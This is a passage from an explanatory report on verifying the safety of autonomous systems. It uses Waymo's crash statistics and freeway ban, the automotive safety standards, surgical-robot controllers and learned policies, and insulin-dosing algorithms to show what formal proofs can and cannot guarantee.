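The strongest evidence for the safety of Waymo's cars is statistical. The company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, described earlier, found 82% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The results have been stable as the mileage has grown. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes an analysis of 220 million miles up to March 2026 that found 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and the figure three months later was 95%.

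IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from an American insurance research institute, also found that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, with 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities. It counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Waymo's own. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) explains that the researchers had to discard about a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or weren't true crashes. Waymo is also the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate such rates for its competitors.

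These records show that the cars are safer than human drivers on average, but they can't establish the very low failure rates required of critical systems. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) gives a typical requirement of about $10^{-8}$ failures per hour and says that AI components alone can't currently guarantee this. At an assumed average speed of 27 mph, 270 million miles take 10 million hours. Even with no failures, that much driving would only support a rate below $3 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, a limit 30 times higher than the requirement. Showing $10^{-8}$ would take about 8 billion miles without a failure.

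An average can also hide a weakness in one type of situation. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November. The state's motor vehicle department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite corrective measures (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo, which says the incidents near the construction site involved no collisions or injuries, then suspended freeway driving in its other markets. This was the second time that year that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From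 California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

A proof of collision avoidance would probably not have prevented these incidents, because a car can keep a safe distance from every person and vehicle while driving down a closed lane. An engineer can add a rule against entering closed lanes, and a planner can easily follow it. But the car must first recognise from cones, signs and parked trucks that the lane is closed, even if its map shows an open road. Police hand signals present the same difficulty, since the rule is simple but its terms cannot be written as a formula.

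### What the standards ask for

The main standards for road vehicles don't require a proof that a car never crashes. They divide the problem by the source of the danger:

| Standard | What it covers | What a proof can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faults in electronics and software | Evidence that the code of a safety layer is correct |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards when nothing is broken, such as a sensor that fails in low sun | Safety in known situations, under stated assumptions |
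| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components, including their training data | Bounds on a network's output |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle | Support for individual claims |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Automated lane keeping | A check that a controller meets the regulation's limits |

ISO 26262 recommends formal verification for software at its two most demanding safety levels, but only as one of several methods. Pek, Koschi and Althoff think the standard favors their design because only the safety layer would need certification, and their prototype of that layer has just a few thousand lines of code. The planner could then change without a new certificate. This is an advantage, but the safety layer still relies on the perception system's list of objects, so perception needs the same scrutiny.

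ISO 21448 applies to situations such as low sun and unusual road closures. Developers who follow it must search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of, as well as deal with the known ones. A proof is little help with the search, because it covers only situations that somebody has already described.

The UN regulation shows how a legal requirement can become a constraint for a verifier. In its original form, it requires the car to avoid a slower vehicle that cuts in, as long as the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision is more than

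$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \cdot 6} + 0.35 \ \text{seconds}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed in m/s. With a difference of 10 m/s, this is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. A car needs exactly this distance if it reacts within 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². A verifier can check whether a controller meets the requirement in a model.

UL 4600 calls for a safety case, a structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. Newer UN rules on automated driving also build on safety cases. Waymo (2023) describes the company's own approach, in which the safety case covers the system, the methods used to develop it, the measures used to validate it and the results. Waymo later published the criteria it uses to decide whether a new version is ready for the road.

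A proof can support one branch of such an argument. Suppose a company claims that its car won't hit a vehicle that brakes ahead. The proof shows that the safety layer always keeps a sufficient gap, given a minimum braking rate for the car, a maximum error in the measured distance and a limit on how hard the other vehicle brakes. To support these assumptions, the company needs track tests for the braking rate, recorded drives for the distance error and traffic data on how hard other vehicles brake. It also has to show that the code in the car matches the algorithm in the proof. The claim that the car recognises a closed lane belongs to another branch, where the evidence has to come from tests and driving records.

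## What has been tried on medical robots

### A boundary that the surgeon can feel

The eye sockets, ear canals, major arteries and nerves lie close together at the base of the skull. One research robot for operations there uses a virtual fixture, a software boundary that pushes back when the surgeon moves the tool towards a forbidden region. In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (2013), Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues proved that the robot's force-feedback algorithm was in general unsafe and described exactly what could go wrong. According to *Finding and Fixing Software Bugs in Surgical Robots* in Medical Design Briefs, the flaw could have made a scalpel or other tool malfunction. Kouskoulas and colleagues then used the same method, an extension of differential dynamic logic, to develop a safe algorithm for the feedback.

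Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides (2013), in *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software*, explain the approach with a simplified controller that has a single boundary. They prove it safe for all possible inputs, however the surgeon pushes. For example, a controller could limit the tool's speed towards the boundary to its distance from the boundary divided by the time until the next update. At 1 mm from the boundary, with 100 updates a second, the limit is 100 mm/s, and no push can carry the tool past the boundary before the controller recalculates. Corners are harder because a controller that applied this rule only to the nearest boundary could let the tool slide along that one and through another.

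These controllers contain no learned parts, and bone hardly moves during an operation. The software still needs the skull's position relative to the tool, and a proof about the controller assumes that position is correct.

### Learned policies, one decision at a time

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) trained a policy in a simulation of the da Vinci robot to lift away the fat covering a kidney tumour, which has to be done before a surgeon can remove the tumour. The policy network receives the position of the instrument's tip, the position of its target, the distance between them and whether the gripper is open. Along each axis, it then moves the tip 0.5 mm forwards or backwards or leaves it where it is.

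During training, the policy lost reward whenever the tip left a safe workspace or the robot's arm touched an organ. Pore and colleagues then checked 11 properties, each for one side of the workspace during either the approach or the lift. Each property requires the network to rate one action below another for every input in some range, so that it doesn't select a move out of the workspace. The verifier bounds the ratings with interval arithmetic and keeps splitting the range until it has proved or refuted the property in each part. The violation rate is the share of the range where the property fails.

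The policy trained with penalties had an average violation rate of 3%, compared with 27% for one trained without them. Both exposed about the same amount of the tumour. The safer policy's rate was zero for nine of the 11 properties, but its worst rate, 24%, was for the side of the workspace where the spine is. The average doesn't show this, even though a collision with the spine is one of the most serious failures in the scene.

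Pore and colleagues describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. This would be true if the robot met every input in the range equally often, but it doesn't. If it spent a tenth of its time in the part of the range where the property fails, it would break the rule in a tenth of its steps, however small that part is. The robot rarely entered such states in 1,000 simulated runs, which is reassuring, but this is a test result rather than a proof.

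A violation rate of zero is more useful. If the range includes every position within 0.5 mm of the limit, and the network never steps outwards from any of them, the tip can't cross the limit. Checking single decisions then proves an invariant. This invariant covers only the tip's position, so the fat could still tear.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (2023) uses a verifier to choose between policies. The task is to steer a colonoscope through a simulated colon with deformable walls, without a separate system that finds the open passage. Training restricts the policy to a predefined set of safe states. The verifier then measures how much each trained policy still violates the safety constraints, and the method selects only a policy that satisfies all of them. This use of verification is sensible because training another policy in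 a simulator is much easier than repairing an unsafe one.

### A learned model of the instrument

A check of single decisions needs no model of how the robot moves. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, add a learned one. Their Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy is a safety filter that uses control barrier functions to correct the actions of an unverified policy. The state $s$ is the position and orientation of the instrument's tip, the action $a$ is a commanded velocity, and the model has the form

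$$\dot s = f(s) + g(s)\,a + \varepsilon$$

A network with 64 hidden neurons learns $f$ and $g$ from 100 demonstrations per task, each 100 steps long. The model is a neural ordinary differential equation, which learns the state's rate of change instead of the next state. This suits a barrier condition, which also concerns a rate of change. $\varepsilon$ is the model's error.

The filter enforces two constraints. The tip must stay outside a no-go zone, which is a fixed sphere or cylinder, and the state must stay within a distance of 0.5 of some demonstrated state, where the model should be accurate. Both conditions include a margin for model error, based on the largest error observed while a policy runs:

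$$E = \max_t\, \lVert \dot s_t^{\text{real}} - \dot s_t^{\text{model}} \rVert$$

Hu and colleagues tested the filter in SurRoL, a simulator for the da Vinci research kit, on four tasks: reaching a needle, picking it up, retrieving gauze and moving a block between pegs. They combined it with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, one trained by imitation, and a controller that follows a given path. Each combination had 60 runs. The cells below give the share of runs with a collision, first without and then with the filter, followed by the share of filtered runs that completed the task without a collision:

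| Zone and task | Reinforcement learning | Imitation | Path following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder, reach needle | 50% → 0%; 100% | 58% → 12%; 50% | 92% → 17%; 27% |
| Cylinder, retrieve gauze | 72% → 0%; 68% | 75% → 18%; 20% | 98% → 0%; 98% |
| Cylinder, pick up needle | 98% → 0%; 87% | 100% → 5%; 12% | 100% → 0%; 88% |
| Cylinder, move block | 57% → 0%; 65% | 100% → 10%; 65% | 68% → 8%; 20% |
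| Sphere, reach needle | 70% → 0%; 100% | 82% → 7%; 45% | 92% → 0%; 100% |
| Sphere, retrieve gauze | 50% → 0%; 82% | 83% → 2%; 28% | 100% → 0%; 100% |
| Sphere, pick up needle | 98% → 0%; 62% | 97% → 2%; 12% | 100% → 0%; 87% |
| Sphere, move block | 58% → 0%; 55% | 100% → 0%; 97% | 47% → 0%; 22% |

The filter prevented most collisions in every setting, and all of them for the policy trained by reinforcement learning. It worked less well with the policy trained by imitation, which picked up the needle in 99% of runs without a zone but in only 12% with a zone and the filter.

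On a real da Vinci research kit, the reinforcement-learning policy entered the zone in all 10 trials without the filter and in none of the 10 with it. Hu and colleagues transferred the learned model from the simulator without changes. Ten trials without a collision are encouraging, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate is still 26%. In another experiment, the robot cut along a planned path on an artificial lung and steered around a sphere representing a critical blood vessel.

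### What the theorem covers

Hu and colleagues also prove that if the robot starts in a safe state, the filter keeps it safe, given the learned model and the measured error. The table shows collisions in up to 18% of filtered runs, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must have failed in those runs. The average safety margin was positive in every filtered setting. Hu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the system stays within its limits, but the average can be positive even when some runs end in collisions.

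One weak assumption in the proof is that the error stays below $E$ near the demonstrations. $E$ is only the largest error observed, so it is not a bound without a further assumption such as smoothness. The permitted distance of 0.5 also looks generous. The paper gives no unit, but if the distance is in metres, like the path lengths, the tip may stray further from the demonstrations than the length of the 35 cm straight test path.

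In the paper's measurements, the error depended on which policy controlled the instrument. It was between 0.4 and 1.6 for the path follower and never exceeded 0.07 for the other two policies. Switching on the filter raised the error in 14 of the 16 settings with these two policies, in one case to 11 times its unfiltered value, probably because the filter pushes the instrument into less familiar states. The published algorithm fixes $E$ before the filter is switched on. If engineers measured $E$ on unfiltered runs, it would usually be too small.

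Timing may also have caused the collisions, since the proof assumes that the filter corrects the motion continuously, while the real filter acts once per time step.

The larger limitation is that the state describes only the instrument and not the tissue, even though Hu and colleagues justify learning the dynamics partly because needle friction and cutting forces are hard to model. Even with a perfect error bound, the theorem would only guarantee that the tip stays out of a fixed region of space. If the artery moves, the region has to move with it, and Hu and colleagues leave detecting no-go zones from camera images to future work.

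### Suturing with a surgeon in reserve

In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) train several policies on the same 100 or so simulated demonstrations of inserting a needle, without using learned dynamics. The robot follows the policies' average. If the policies disagree much more than they did in familiar situations, the system is meant to return control to the surgeon.

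In simulation, the disagreement rose when the needle fell, when the camera had a poor view and when the artificial tissue moved after the needle had entered it. The detector could be slow to react. In one illustrated run, the needle fell at step 8 but the detector didn't react until step 30, perhaps because the gripper and the tissue hid most of the needle from the camera. Empleo and colleagues left the policies in control in all these tests to see what the policies would do next, so the handover to a surgeon remains untested.

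A barrier function provides a second layer of protection. Once a stitch has begun, the needle's tip must stay inside an ellipsoid around the wound, so that the robot can't pull the needle away and tear the tissue. If $(x, y, z)$ is the tip's position relative to the centre, and the ellipsoid has half-widths $a$, $b$ and $c$, the condition is

$$(x/a)^2 + (y/b)^2 + (z/c)^2 \leq 1$$

The filter chooses a safe velocity and leaves the motors to a standard controller. The guarantee therefore needs no model of the robot's dynamics, but it does require the robot to reach the requested velocity quickly enough. This requirement is easier to test than a full model, but the da Vinci's instruments make it less certain. Cables drive the instruments and the sensors sit at the motor end, so when the cables are slack, the tip may not be where the software calculates. Long instruments also bend against tissue.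 Empleo and colleagues propose adding these effects as a disturbance with a known maximum, which would have to be measured.

They applied the barrier function only to a recorded motion. Their simulator could not run the necessary control loop more than once a second, whereas the real research kit accepts at least 100 commands a second.

### Learned models of blood glucose

Automated insulin delivery poses the same verification problem as medical robots but with fewer variables, though an insulin pump is not a robot. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body absorb glucose. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump injects it. The usual constraint is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Too much insulin can kill within hours, and no system can remove insulin after injecting it.

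Some of these algorithms predict glucose with a neural network. People inject insulin when they eat, so in recorded data a dose often comes just before a rise in glucose. A network trained on such data may learn that insulin raises glucose, and a controller that plans with it could then give insulin to somebody whose glucose is already low. Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, used bounds on the network to check whether more insulin always lowers the predicted glucose. Their networks trained in the standard way on data from real patients failed this check.

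This is a good property to verify because the direction of the effect is the same for everyone, so the check requires no exact model of the patient. However, it can't show that a prediction is accurate. A network that predicts a fall of 1 mg/dL when the real fall is 50 mg/dL would pass.

Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, found a similar gap between accuracy and correctness. Their network takes an hour of glucose, insulin and meal data from simulated patients and predicts the next half hour. Its typical error was 3 mg/dL, well within their limit of 12. But when they tried to prove properties such as "a large meal raises glucose" over the full range of the data, the network violated every property they checked. Some counterexamples may be combinations of readings that would not occur in a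 real patient, but the results on narrower ranges were fragile too. One prediction about a meal was provably above 200 mg/dL when glucose started at exactly 180, but the property failed when glucose could start anywhere from 180 to 183.

A larger network with about 200 neurons satisfied some properties that the small one violated, but violated one that the small one satisfied. One proof about the larger network took 16 days. Verifiers have become much faster since then, but an engineer who retrains the network for a new patient would still have to repeat every proof.

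### A simple model that limits a complicated one

In *GlucOS*, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) let an unverified network choose insulin doses but limit the harm it can do. They argue that over a long enough period, every correct algorithm has to deliver about the same total insulin, because the total depends on what the person eats. Algorithms differ mainly in timing. A network that predicts a meal can give insulin early, while a simple formula gives it only after glucose rises.

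Every five minutes, GlucOS calculates the network's dose and the formula's dose, and tracks the accumulated difference between them. The network's total may exceed the formula's by at most three hours' worth of background insulin, the amount a person needs even without food. For someone who needs 1 unit an hour, that is 3 units. If the predicted meal never comes, the glucose that the body produces over the next three hours helps to use up the excess. This resembles the Simplex architecture, but GlucOS limits the accumulated difference instead of switching at the edge of a recoverable set. The limit doesn't guarantee that glucose never falls too low, as Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge.

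They tested the limit on 21 virtual patients with a network altered to give ten times the correct dose. Without the limit, the patients' glucose was below 70 mg/dL the whole time, which would have killed a real person. With it, they spent 78% of the time in the safe range. When the network was unaltered, the limit reduced their time in range only from 88% to 87%.

The formal proofs cover the code that delivers insulin. Venugopalan and colleagues translated their program into Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, and found nine bugs. The core algorithms were all correct, and the bugs were in less prominent code that interacted with them, such as user settings. The proofs distinguish the true glucose level from the sensor's reading and assume that the sensor's error stays within the manufacturer's limits. They apply to the Dafny version, which the researchers translated back by hand,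 line by line, testing each function.

A proof about code cannot establish how a body will respond, so GlucOS also compares the observed change in glucose with the expected one. If they differ by 30 mg/dL per hour or more, it stops delivering insulin. If the difference persists for two hours, it alerts the user and switches to manual control. In 90 days of use by one person, the difference reached that limit 9% of the time, but never long enough to trigger manual control. In the week that the researchers examined closely, exercise caused every episode that lasted half an hour or more.

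That person is the only one who has used the full system. In one week with the network, his glucose was in range 97.2% of the time and never too low. The other six participants used only its warnings of low glucose. They spent 1.6% of the time below 70 mg/dL, down from 2.7%.

### A proof meets a better simulator

Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, aim for a stronger result, a proof that glucose itself stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. They use a standard model with three variables: glucose, the insulin in the blood, and the delayed effect of that insulin on glucose. If $G$ is the amount by which glucose exceeds its fasting level $G_b$, $X$ is the insulin effect and $D$ is the glucose that arrives from food, then

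$$\dot G = -S_G\,G - X\,(G + G_b) + D$$

Here $S_G$ is the rate at which the body returns to its fasting glucose level without extra insulin. The patient's parameters may take any value in a stated range, and meals may be unannounced as long as $D$ stays below a limit. The proof shows that near the upper glucose limit, the insulin effect outweighs the largest permitted meal. Near the lower glucose limit, the pump is off and the body's own recovery outweighs the insulin still active.

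The theorem holds only if the controller's settings satisfy six inequalities, and these look very strict with the paper's average parameters. At 70 mg/dL, with a fasting level of 80, the body raises glucose by $0.028 \times 10 = 0.28$ mg/dL per minute. The remaining insulin effect must therefore be below $0.28/70 = 0.004$ per minute. Given this bound, another inequality limits the change in the controller's target for the insulin effect to 0.0001 from one minute to the next. But the largest simulated meal supplies at least 2.4 mg/dL per minute at its peak, so the target has to rise to about 0.0135 at the upper limit. This takes more than two hours at the permitted rate, so the theorem would not cover a meal that raises glucose from 125 to 180 mg/dL in less time.

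In 300 simulated three-day runs of the controller, with varied patients and meals, glucose never left the range. Singh and colleagues then tried the same controller on a more realistic simulator with 13 variables. With three meals a day, six virtual patients' glucose was above 180 mg/dL for an average of 6.6% of the time and never fell below 70.

This is a good result by clinical standards, since the usual target is at least 70% of the time in range. It falls short of the 100% that the theorem guarantees because the theorem was proved for a three-variable model of the body, and the result comes from a larger model. The three-variable model leaves out, among other things, the time insulin takes to move from under the skin into the blood. Singh and colleagues state that extending the proof to the larger model is an open problem.

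### Tissue, patients and rare failures

Glucose control is easier to verify than surgery because researchers have equations for glucose, a sensor measures it all day, and a useful model needs only three variables. No comparable equations describe how a particular patient's tissue stretches, slips and tears.

Some surgical models predict how tissue behaves, including the video model Cosmos-Surg-dVRK and the model that the pancreas robot CADeT uses. Experiments support both, but neither has a proven error bound, and Cosmos-Surg-dVRK is far too large for today's network verifiers. A verifier could handle a smaller model that tracks a few points on an organ, but someone would still have to justify that model's error bound.

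Differences between patients make such a bound wide. One of the virtual patients in the glucose study was three times as sensitive to insulin as the other, and a guarantee that covers both has to allow for the whole range. A single patient also changes over time, as the effect of exercise on GlucOS shows. During an operation, bleeding, swelling and the surgeon's cuts alter the tissue within minutes.

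Failures are also rare in the data. Bagheri and colleagues simulated 20 patients for 40 days and got about 230,000 readings. Only 0.11% of these showed low glucose, which is about 250 readings, or 21 hours in total. A model could be badly wrong about every low reading and still meet an error limit that holds for 99.8% of the data. An engineer can generate more low readings with a glucose simulator, but a surgical team can't tear arteries to collect examples. A simulator can replace those examples only if it already models tearing accurately.

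### What regulators ask for

Safety cases are also used in medicine, where they are called assurance cases. Bagheri and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has suggested since 2014 that makers of infusion pumps submit one. Under 2012 FDA guidance, artificial pancreas systems should have accurate sensors, safe doses and a usable design. The most important requirement is that the device not make dangerously high or low glucose more frequent or more severe. A proof can't establish this, because doing so requires comparing outcomes in real patients with and without the device. For surgical robots, the international standard IEC 80601-2-77 covers basic safety and essential performance.

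Bagheri and colleagues show where a proof could fit into an assurance case. They split the controller's safety into two claims: that the doses are safe if the glucose predictions are right, and that the predictions are right. Verifiers can already do much to establish the first claim. The second depends on the patient, so the assurance case has to state whether its evidence concerns one person or a whole population. An assurance case for a surgical robot would also have to separate the instrument's motion, which engineers can model and test on a bench, from the tissue's response, which they have to measure in patients.
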